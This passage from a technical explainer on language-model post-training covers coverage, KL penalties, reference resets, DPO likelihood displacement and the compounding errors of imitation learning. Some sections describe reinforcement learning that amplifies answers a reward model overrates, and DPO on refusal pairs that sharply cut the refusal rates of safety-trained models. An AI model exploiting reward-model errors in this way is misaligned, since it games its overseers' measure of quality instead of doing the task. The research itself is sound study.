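Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 squares the multiplier, so in theory it helps the weakest model more than a thousandfold improvement from SFT. But the same multiplier applies to answers that the reward model overrates. If one answer in a million is nonsense that scores 1 point above everything else, it makes up about 2% of the optimum's answers at β = 0.1 and nearly all of them at β = 0.05. SFT doesn't use the reward model, so it raises the probability of the demonstrated kind of answer without promoting the answers that the reward model overrates.

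### Training must first sample a good answer

The formula describes where perfect training would end. Actual training learns from samples, and the chance that a group of eight contains at least one good answer is $1-(1-p)^8$, where $p$ is the probability that a single answer is good. This chance is 57% when $p$ is 0.1, but only 0.8% when $p$ is 0.001. When $p$ is one in a million, only about one group in 125,000 contains a good answer. GRPO has nothing to reinforce in the other groups, because all their answers have the same reward. A weak starting model may therefore never reach even the 2% that the formula allows.

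Larger groups help only in part. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) shows that the expected gradient for a prompt also vanishes when the rewards of the model's answers barely vary, even if the average reward is far from its maximum. Because this is the expected gradient, it would be small even with unlimited samples. In the two-answer case, if training adjusts the log-odds of the good answer, the average reward changes at the rate $\Delta\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the good answer and $\Delta$ is the reward gap between the two answers. With a gap of 1, this rate is 0.09 at $p = 0.1$, about 0.001 at $p = 0.001$, and about a millionth when $p$ is one in a million. So when the model is nearly always wrong, a small change to its weights barely changes its average reward.

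The same paper reports that these vanishing gradients were common in a benchmark for reinforcement training and made learning extremely slow. A preliminary SFT stage was the most promising of the remedies it compares, and fairly few SFT steps on as few as 1% of the prompts could be enough. Similarly, Raghavendra and colleagues found that a small share of demonstrations accounted for most of the improvement in mathematics.

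### A measure of coverage

Researchers call the probability that a model gives to good answers its coverage, and they have several ways to measure it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, start from Best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. They define the coverage profile of a model $\hat\pi$ relative to a distribution $\pi$ of answers worth imitating:

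$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \mathbb{P}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of answers sampled from $\pi$ that are at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under $\pi$, so a lower value means better coverage. If an answer has probability 0.1 under $\pi$ and 0.001 under the model, the ratio is 100. That answer counts as missing for a budget of $N = 50$ samples but not for $N = 200$.

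Best-of-N works if the model's coverage profile is good, and only then, as Chen and colleagues prove. When Best-of-N draws a number of samples proportional to $N$, it loses reward of the same order as $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ relative to a target policy. The training data can include wrong answers, as long as correct ones are not too rare. If a tenth of the data's answers are correct and the model fails to cover a share ε of the data at level $N/10$, the error is about 10ε.

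Pretraining and SFT both minimise cross-entropy, not the coverage profile. Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model, which is the mean of $\log(\pi/\hat\pi)$. The coverage profile is the share of answers for which that logarithm exceeds $\log N$. A few very badly covered answers can therefore make the KL divergence enormous but hardly affect the coverage profile.

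In the paper's simplest example, one kind of answer occurs once in a thousand examples, and the training set has 500 examples. There is about a 61% chance that the training set contains no such answer. A model that matches the observed frequencies then gives it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite even though the model misses only 0.1% of the answers.

Long answers have a similar effect, because small errors on each token add up over the sequence. Chen and colleagues describe a class of models whose KL divergence grows in proportion to the length of the answer. The general bound linking the two measures suggests a sampling budget of about $N \approx e^{\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon}$ for an error of ε. At ε = 0.2, a divergence of 2 implies roughly 22,000 samples. Doubling the answer length doubles the divergence to 4 and raises the budget to almost 500 million. If sampling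 really required that many, it would be impractical for long answers.

Their main theorem shows that the actual requirement can be far lower. If a model gives an answer in the training set at most $1/N$ of its true probability, the model's log-likelihood for that example is at least $\log N$ below that of the true distribution. A model that fails to cover many answers has this gap on each of them, so it is unlikely to have the highest likelihood overall. This limits the share of uncovered answers to roughly the complexity of the model class divided by $n\log N$, where $n$ is the number of examples, plus a term for rare answers that the data happened to miss. The general bound has no explicit factor for answer length. In this sense, next-token training improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy.

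In small models trained on a graph-reasoning task, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to answer length, while the coverage profile didn't change with length. For large $N$, the coverage profile was also a better predictor than KL divergence of the chance that at least one of $N$ samples was correct. In one run, the KL divergence kept improving while coverage got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss may be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues propose choosing the checkpoint by a tournament instead. The tournament compares each checkpoint with every other one and counts the held-out answers to which it assigns a probability at least $N$ times lower than the other does. It selects the checkpoint whose highest count against any other is lowest.

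The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data exactly, that the prompts are the same in both stages, and that training finds the maximum-likelihood model. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on one example at a time, may not find that model, and its coverage can still depend on answer length. Normalising the size of each update removes this dependence in the linear models the paper analyses. The strongest result concerns Best-of-N, and Chen and colleagues say that nobody knows the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed.

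### How much sampling a poor start costs

Could a better algorithm make up for poor coverage? Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) address this in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They measure coverage by the largest factor by which the KL-penalised optimum raises the probability of any answer:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;\le\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$$

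$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The inequality holds because the penalty limits how far the optimum can move from the reference policy. Sampling from the reference policy and discarding some answers so that the rest follow the optimal policy takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws per accepted answer. In the worked example at β = 0.1, that is about 960 draws if good answers start at one in a thousand. If they start at one in a million, it is about 21,500 draws, and only 2% of the accepted answers are good.

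Foster and colleagues count separately the answers that the algorithm samples from the model and the answers for which it requests a reward, which may mean paying a human judge or running a slow proof checker. Poor coverage need not increase the number of rewards. An earlier algorithm, XPO, which adds a bonus to DPO for trying unfamiliar answers, can learn from a modest number of rewards whatever the coverage, but nobody knows how to solve its training problem efficiently.

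The number of sampled answers has no such escape. The lower bound applies to policies that adjust the reference policy through $d$ fixed features of an answer, which resembles training only the last layer of a network. The algorithm knows neither the features nor the reference probabilities in advance and learns about an answer only by sampling it. With rewards that differ by at most 1 and $d$ at least $\beta^{-3}$, there are problems on which any successful algorithm must do one of two things. It must request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible answers, or it must draw a number of samples of the order of

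$$\min\big\{\,C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{1/(2\beta)}\,\big\}$$

The proof uses a problem with one high-reward answer hidden among many others. The algorithm can sample from the reference policy until it finds the hidden answer, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws. Or it can adjust the policy to try to make that answer common, but the number of directions to try grows exponentially with $d$. The algorithm can't use feedback to avoid this choice, because feedback on other answers gives almost no information about the hidden one.

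At β = 0.1 the second term in the minimum is only about 150, so the theorem describes how the amount of sampling can grow but does not estimate the length of a real training run. Real answers also have more structure in common than the hidden answer has with its neighbours. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that requests few rewards and needs an amount of sampling that grows polynomially with $C_{\text{cov}}$. Under a further assumption, algorithms that explore token by token can rely on coverage of single tokens, which is usually much better than coverage of whole answers.

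*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, getting coverage takes about as many demonstrations as reaching a low error rate with supervised training alone. It studies rewards for complete answers and a learner that outputs a simple linear next-token model. To give correct answers more than an exponentially small probability on all but roughly a fraction ε of prompts, the supervised stage needs a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε. With about that many, supervised training alone already brings the error rate down to around ε.

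This seems to conflict with the finding that SFT on 1% of the prompts can be enough. The results probably differ because the linear learner starts with no information beyond its demonstrations, whereas a pretrained language model can often solve the problem already and needs only a few examples to make the right kind of answer common. A small supervised stage should therefore work better for a format or an existing skill than for something the base model has never learned.

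### Resetting the reference during training

Good coverage at the start can also disappear during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show this in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They measure coverage by the average number of samples needed to see an optimal answer:

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x\mid x)}\right]$$

$\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of best answers to prompt $x$. Best-of-N fails on at most a fraction $\mathcal{C}_\pi/N$ of prompts, so a model with $\mathcal{C}_\pi = 6$ needs at most 600 samples per prompt to fail on no more than 1% of them. $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ is an average over prompts, and the hardest prompts dominate it. If a model finds a best answer half the time on 99% of prompts and one time in a million on the rest, its $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ is about 10,000.

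Huang and colleagues analyse REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, which raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. They construct a problem with a single prompt and a good base model ($\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}$ at most 6) where REINFORCE makes the best answer exponentially rare, even though the average reward rises at every step. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the best reward grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause.

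Reward and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives the best answer, with a reward of 1, 10% of the time, a decent answer with a reward of 0.9 80% of the time, and a worthless answer with a reward of 0 the other 10%. The average reward is 0.82. REINFORCE changes each answer's score in proportion to the answer's probability times how far its reward is above or below the average. This product is $0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.018$ for the best answer and $0.8 \times 0.08 = 0.064$ for the decent one. The decent answer's score rises more because the model gives that answer more often. Probability therefore shifts to the decent answer from both the best and the worthless ones, and the average reward rises.

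A KL penalty for leaving the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak if the final policy is to differ much from the base model, and a weak penalty starts to pull the model back only after coverage has become exponentially worse. Huang and colleagues recommend a strong penalty and a reference policy that moves. Training makes a small improvement, the improved model becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy after $T$ rounds is

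$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

One round at β = 0.1 raises the probability of the one-in-a-million answer to about 2%. A second round multiplies the odds by 22,000 again and raises the probability to 99.8%, the same as a single round at β = 0.05. Resets reach the same distribution in smaller steps, and if each step is exact, the best answers never become rarer along the way. The main theorem allows for small errors in each round. For most prompts, every model in the sequence still gives a best answer at least half as often as the base model did.

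Resets therefore weaken the argument that a fixed reference policy permanently limits what training can achieve. The starting model still matters, because resets can preserve the coverage that the base model or SFT supplied but can't create it. For the version of PPO that Huang and colleagues analyse, the bound on the number of samples is still proportional to $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}$. And with right-or-wrong rewards, a batch without a correct answer still gives a gradient of zero, whatever the reference policy is.

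Resets also have the same drawback as a low β. The analysis assumes that the reward is exactly what the developer wants. With a learned reward model, every reset would amplify the reward model's mistakes again, and no penalty would keep the final model close to the original supervised one. The guarantees on how much training is needed apply to models with fixed features and to single answers, not to long interactions with tools. Some developers, including DeepSeek and the ProRL project, already reset the reference, while others keep it fixed or leave out the penalty.

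### DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answer

DPO trains on answers already in the dataset, so it doesn't have to find good ones by sampling. Its weakness is that its loss depends only on how much the probability of the chosen answer has changed relative to that of the rejected answer since training began.

Consider a pair in which the reference policy gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −10 and the rejected one −11. After some training, the values are −12 and −20. The chosen answer's log-ratio to the reference is then −2 and the rejected answer's is −9. At β = 0.1 the loss is

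$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\times[(-2)-(-9)]\big) = -\log\sigma(0.7) \approx 0.40$$

The loss has fallen from 0.69 at the start, so training appears to be going well even though the chosen answer is now $e^2$, or about 7.4, times less likely than before. The rejected answer is about 8,100 times less likely. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability both answers lost has gone to answers outside the pair, and the loss contains no term for those.

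Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and distinguish benign cases from catastrophic ones. They trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred and rejected answers were single tokens. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, which was harmless because variants such as lowercase "yes" took its place. Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and much of that probability went to the opposite answer, "Yes".

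Razin and colleagues explain this geometrically. A language model stores a vector for each token and gives a token a high score if its vector points in the same direction as the model's internal state. A DPO update moves that state along the difference between the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of that meaning. The resulting vector can point towards quite different tokens, including ones with the opposite meaning.

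The same thing happened in safety training, on a larger scale. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts from Llama 3 8B Instruct, marked refusals as better than compliance, and ran DPO. The share of prompts the model refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma 2B IT, a small Google model, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models were already fairly safe, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and a reward model had picked the better one. Training the models to prefer one refusal to another made them less likely to refuse at all.

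Near-identical pairs are common in ordinary preference data too. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pair from UltraFeedback in which both answers were the single word "Female", and another in which the answers differed only in whether they called Dan "the protagonist". For 71% of test pairs, an update that makes a supervised Llama 3 8B less likely to give the rejected answer also makes it less likely to give the chosen one. After DPO, the average log-probability of the chosen answers fell even on pairs outside the training set.

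### What SFT on the chosen answers can and cannot fix

Rafailov and colleagues advise running SFT on the chosen answers before DPO when the preference data comes from another model. This raises the probability of those answers and others like them, so the model can still give them if DPO then lowers their probability moderately. SFT also teaches the format that both answers in a pair share.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers doesn't stop displacement, in which preference training lowers the probability of those answers. The reference policy is a copy of the supervised model, so the DPO loss depends only on how far log-probabilities move from where SFT left them. If SFT raises the chosen answer's log-probability from −30 to −10, DPO still begins at a loss of 0.69, and a later fall to −12 doesn't increase the loss as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls further.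 SFT on the chosen answer also tends to raise the probability of a rejected answer that resembles it. Razin and colleagues ran SFT before their single-token experiments and found similar displacement when they left it out, so SFT neither causes displacement nor prevents it.

Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss is more direct, because it penalises any fall in the chosen answer's probability. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals. Razin and colleagues raised the refusal rate by more than the SFT term did by choosing better pairs. They scored each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of its two answers were, then ran DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Yang and colleagues instead reduce the weight of the rejected answer in the loss, which keeps chosen answers more likely but makes the model separate them less clearly from rejected ones.

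A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) shows how close DPO can come to SFT. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?* they assume that chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, and find the policy that minimises the loss:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

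If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference policy, DPO's target reduces to $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen answers, which is also the target of SFT on those answers. The accompanying experiments support the idea that chosen answers matter most. Better chosen answers consistently improved the model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference.

Pan and colleagues also argue that DPO has no signal to promote a good answer that is missing from the data. In their idealised theorem, the probability of such an answer doesn't change. The experiments with "No" and "Never" show that it can change a lot in a real network, where all answers share the same weights. But whether it rises or falls depends on the network's geometry rather than on anyone's preferences.

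### Fixed answers need wider coverage than fresh ones

RLHF is less exposed to this problem because it computes its KL penalty on answers the model currently gives. If an odd answer becomes common, RLHF samples it during training and penalises it because the reference model rarely gives it. DPO compares the model with the reference model only on the answers in the dataset.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that the difference can be unlimited. Their counterexample has three possible answers, and the reference policy gives only the first two. For example, suppose those two each have a probability of 0.5 and the same true reward, so the correct policy leaves both at 0.5. If DPO's implied reward is too low by 0.05 for both, then at β = 0.1 each probability is multiplied by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, and falls to 0.30. The remaining 39% goes to the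 third answer, which no judge has seen. The DPO loss is the same as for the correct policy because the ratio between the first two answers hasn't changed, but the KL divergence from the reference is infinite because the reference never gives the third answer.

To rule out such failures, DPO needs global coverage, meaning that the reference policy, which supplies the data in this analysis, must give reasonable probability to every answer that any policy might produce. RLHF needs only local coverage, which applies to policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. This guarantee requires bounded reward model scores, which developers can ensure by clipping. The trained policy's divergence is then at most $2R'/\beta$, where $R'$ is the largest score. Even local coverage is a nontrivial condition, since a policy with a small KL divergence can still make some answers exponentially more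 likely than the reference does.

Song and colleagues tested this explanation with a hybrid method, HyPO, which uses the ordinary DPO loss on fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled answers from the model. For summaries by a model with 2.8 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the output of DPO in 44% of comparisons and that of HyPO in 51%. The KL divergence from the supervised model was 69 with DPO and 49 with HyPO. Since HyPO needed no new judgements, the gain suggests that fresh samples help partly by keeping the model close to the supervised model.

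Sampling the pairs from the model just once, before training, doesn't give the same protection. Razin and colleagues sampled them this way in the refusal experiment, and the model still moved away from its refusals because the pairs stayed fixed while the model changed.

A fall in both probabilities can be useful. Song and colleagues describe a case in which the dataset doesn't contain the best answer, but the features of the two answers it does contain indicate what it is. DPO can then lower the probability of both and raise that of the best answer. So a falling probability for chosen answers is a warning sign, but only checking the model's new answers can show whether training did any harm.

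### Why a reward model misjudges unfamiliar answers

Fresh sampling protects against answers that are rare under the reference policy, but it relies on a reward model to score answers. Developers train the reward model on a limited range of answers too, usually from supervised models. Its training loss is an average over those answers, so an error on a very rare kind of answer hardly affects the loss.

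Suppose one training answer in 10,000 is of a certain kind, and the reward model overrates that kind by 10 points but scores everything else perfectly. The average squared error is $10^2/10{,}000 = 0.01$, which looks very good. If reinforcement learning makes this kind of answer half of the output, the average squared error rises to 50. In general, a shift in the policy can multiply the error by as much as the largest ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. The same ratio measures coverage, which is why the guarantees of Song and colleagues get worse as coverage does.

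Reinforcement learning also makes such a shift likely, because it makes high-scoring answers more common. These include answers that the reward model overrates, while those it underrates become rarer and do little further damage. The KL penalty slows this down, but its protection disappears quickly as β falls, as the table of optima shows.

For the same reason, a developer can't simply train a base model with a reward model built for a supervised model. Early in training, a base model often responds with a list of further questions, or gives a correct answer and then runs on into an imaginary conversation, and the reward model has little basis for scoring such text. One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the model changes, as Stiennon and colleagues did repeatedly. For tasks with a definite answer, a program that checks the result avoids much of the problem because it applies the same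 test to familiar and unfamiliar text. However, a weak model still has to produce a correct answer before the check can reward it.

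## Why is imitation not enough on its own?

Even if a model already gives good answers after SFT, preference training can add something that more demonstrations may not. The main reasons are that demonstrations leave some things out, and that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Another well-known objection to relying on imitation is that small errors build up over a long sequence. It comes from research on imitation learning, much of it on robots and video games, and newer results weaken it.

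### SFT as behaviour cloning

In behaviour cloning, a learner trains to predict what an expert does in each situation. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes language models in similar terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token, which is then added to the text. The expert is the person or model that wrote the demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is then behaviour cloning with the log loss, the negative log-probability of the expert's tokens.

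During SFT, the text before each token comes from a demonstration, but when the model answers a user, it has to continue text it wrote itself. If it gets a sum wrong in the second line of a solution, it has to continue from a mistake the demonstrator never made, and it may have seen no example of what to do next.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a model has a probability ε of choosing a wrong token at each position while it is still on the expert's path, and that an answer has $H$ tokens. In the worst case, every token after the first error is bad too. The first error falls at position $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils the remaining $H-t+1$ tokens. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, add up these losses to explain the classical bound:

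$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\;\lesssim\;\min\{H,\;\varepsilon H^2\}$$

For ε = 0.001 and $H$ = 100, the bound is 10 bad tokens per answer, while the sum is about 4.9. Roughly 90% of answers contain no error, and in the rest about half the tokens are bad on average. At 1,000 tokens the sum is about 368, so an answer ten times as long has about 75 times as many bad tokens on average.

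The loss is much smaller if a mistake can be repaired. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) prove a bound of $u\varepsilon H$, where $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If a mistake affects only one token, $u$ is 1 and the expected loss is 0.1 tokens instead of 10.

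In the quadratic bound, ε is the error rate on the expert's path, whereas in the linear bound it is the error rate in the states the learner reaches. So the learner, not just the expert, has to know how to recover from a mistake, and flawless demonstrations don't teach that.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to supply the missing examples. The learner first trains on the expert's own runs. It then acts on its own, and the expert records the action the expert would have taken in every state the learner reaches. The learner retrains on these corrections and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats.

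"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tests DAgger, a method in which the expert also labels the situations the learner gets into. One test was a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. With ordinary behaviour cloning, more laps by a human expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to get back from the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart stopped falling off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its data never showed how to get unstuck.

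Their third task is the closest to writing text. A program reads a handwritten word one character at a time, using its guess at the previous character as a clue. It identified 83.6% of characters correctly when trained with the true previous character, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. Learning from its own mistakes helped much less here than in the games. Ross and colleagues note that the program's earlier guesses affect only a small part of its input. The tokens a language model has already generated often make up most of its input.

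Using DAgger on a language model would require a demonstrator to supply the right next token at every position in the model's half-finished answers. This is impractical for people, but a stronger model can do it in an approach called on-policy distillation.

DAgger also can't remove the quadratic cost in general. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that for any learner, there is a problem on which its loss relative to the expert is at least of the order of

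$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,H^2}{N}$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $N$ the number of expert runs. This remains true if the learner can question the expert during those runs. The proof relies on states that the learner never visits in training. It knows neither what the expert would do there nor where each action leads, and in the constructed problem a wrong choice is costly for the rest of the run. A drifting kart can steer back, so DAgger's success in the racing game doesn't conflict with the theorem.

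This lower bound applies poorly to language models because it treats every state as a separate problem. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion different two-token openings, and no dataset could cover them all. A language model uses the same weights in every context, so what it learns from one opening also affects what it does after the others.

### Why the log loss can avoid the cost of length

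Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse behaviour cloning with shared weights and the log loss. For a demonstrator who always responds to the same state in the same way, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$J$ is the average total reward, $\pi^*$ the demonstrator and $\hat\pi$ the trained model. $R$ is the largest total reward an answer can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose from, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The length $H$ doesn't appear, whereas the classical analysis multiplies a similar expression by $H$. The guarantee is independent of length under these conditions:

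- The class of models contains one that reproduces the demonstrator exactly.
- The largest total reward doesn't grow with length. For example, an answer earns 1 if its conclusion is correct and 0 otherwise.
- The class doesn't become more complex as answers get longer. Using the same weights at every position helps to meet this condition.

If every token can earn a separate reward, $R$ equals $H$, and the bound grows in proportion to length but not to its square.

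The proof measures error over whole answers instead of single tokens. Until the model first departs from the demonstrator, both have written the same text. The chance that they disagree somewhere in an answer is therefore the same whether the demonstrator or the model is writing, so an error rate for whole demonstrations also applies to the model's own answers.

In the worked example, a model with independent errors at a rate of 0.001 per token departs from the demonstrator in 9.5% of 100-token answers, so it would disagree with about 95 of 1,000 demonstrations. If the model class contains a model that agrees with all of them, training to the lowest loss should select that one. The classical bound calculates the damage from a given error rate ε, whereas Foster and colleagues ask how much error is likely to remain after training on $n$ demonstrations, so the two results are compatible.

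People don't answer a prompt the same way every time. When the demonstrator's answers vary, the guaranteed error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations rather than twice as many. The guarantee still doesn't depend on length, as long as the total reward stays bounded.

In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues lengthened the task from 50 steps to 500 and found no significant increase in the gap between imitator and expert. The gap did grow with length when a small GPT-2 model learned to close sequences of three kinds of brackets. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer bracket problems requiring a more complex model, and a rough measure of complexity based on the expert's weights rose with length. Many long answers probably resemble the bracket task, since a longer proof, for example,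 is often harder.

Answer length also matters when no available model can match the demonstrator, as when a small model imitates a much larger one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares two distributions over whole answers. Even if the best available model has an error of $\varepsilon^2$, next-token training can select one whose error is of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the answer length in tokens. In the worst case, every training objective that adds up a loss over tokens has this problem. Other methods avoid it in principle, but the known ones take far more computation.

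### Do models fail on long tasks in practice?

A popular version of the compounding argument, associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, assumes that a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects an error. It then completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate the number of steps at which the success rate falls to one half:

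$$H_{0.5} \approx \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. So even under the pessimistic assumptions, better imitation can let a model manage much longer tasks.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All except the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

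To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even after an error-free history, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models had the same weakness, but "thinking" models, which reason in text before they answer, did not.

These results show that a model's own mistakes can cause more mistakes, as the classical theory predicts, but not that SFT is the cause, because the study didn't compare models before and after each training stage. The claim that SFT must fail on long answers is therefore too strong. Whether SFT succeeds depends on whether the model can represent what the demonstrator does, whether there is enough data for the harder parts of a long task, and whether the model can correct itself.

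### What demonstrations leave out

An expert who makes no mistakes gives no examples of correcting them. Foster and colleagues construct a problem in which this matters a great deal, even though it has only two steps, too few for errors to build up. The expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but a simple second action can repair a bad first one. A learner that tries its own first action and then sees the expert's response solves the problem after a few attempts. A learner with only demonstrations has to copy the complicated rule, which takes far more data.

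This lesson applies somewhat differently to language models. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model normally can't delete a token it has already written. It can still correct a mistake in later text, which helps in a long chain of reasoning but less so if the wrong token has already ended the answer. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise such corrections, although a score for the whole answer is less informative than the correct action DAgger provides at every step.

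Demonstrations also don't show a model what to avoid, and treating its own answers as bad examples doesn't solve this by itself. SPIN is a method that treats each demonstration as the chosen answer and a fresh sample from the model as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues prove that, for a simplified form of SPIN, the average update is the same as SFT's. Pushing down every answer in proportion to how often the model gives it has no overall effect, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. Bad examples become useful when a judgement separates them from the model's better answers.

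Even perfect imitation only reproduces the demonstrator's distribution of answers, so if the demonstrator solves 70% of problems, the imitator does too. With a reliable checker, a developer could draw four independent answers to each problem from the imitator and keep a correct one. If each answer had a 70% chance of being correct on every problem, at least one of the four would be correct 99% of the time, and training could then make the correct answers more common. A developer could instead remove the demonstrator's failures before SFT, but that also requires a way to judge which answers are wrong.

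### Why train a separate judge?

DPO trains the language model directly on preference pairs, whereas RLHF first trains a reward model on them. Swamy and colleagues ask why this extra step should help, since a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training data, and sampling new answers doesn't produce new human judgements. They prove that if the reward model and the language model can express the same set of preferences, and both stages of training work perfectly, DPO and RLHF produce the same policy.

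In practice, online training did better than offline training when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO for every run to rule out differences between optimisers, and both versions started from the same SFT model. The offline version learned directly from human preference pairs. For the online version, the current model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on those same human pairs ranked them, and DPO used the best and worst as a new pair. Across several dataset sizes, the online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. A round of online training also improved models that had already finished offline DPO.

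They considered five possible explanations before proposing their own.

| Possible explanation | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples contain extra information | Theoretical argument only | The reward model learned from the same pairs, so its labels add no new human preferences |
| Offline DPO fails to keep the model near its reference | Both versions used the same regularisation | The gap remained |
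| Fresh samples make optimisation easier | Nearly three times as many prompts for online training | Almost no further gain |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | All pairs came from the SFT model, with GPT-4o as judge | Online training still improved the DPO model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | Comparison with the rewards implied by DPO | True, but they were also better on familiar answers, which this doesn't explain |

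Swamy and colleagues accept that some of these factors may contribute, but they favour an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, meaning that recognising a good answer can be simpler than producing one. In a maze, a judge only has to check whether a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to know the right turn at every junction. If networks learn simple rules from less data, training on preference pairs will produce a good judge sooner than a good policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal under some simple judge.

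DPO doesn't get this advantage, even though its formula contains an implied reward. It builds that reward from the probabilities of individual tokens, and scoring a token correctly requires predicting how the rest of the answer will go, which is as hard as learning to write the answer.

In the summarization experiments, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the language model, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Swamy and colleagues also tried to remove the gap in difficulty between judging and writing. When summaries had only two words, so that writing one took little planning, online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. They then scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written reference. A perfect judge would need to know the reference, and anyone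 who knew it could copy it, so judging was as hard as writing. Online training brought no improvement in this case.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but other explanations are possible. Two-word summaries leave any method less room to improve. In the word-overlap test, the reward model couldn't see the references for new posts, and almost any theory would predict that online training fails with a poor reward model.

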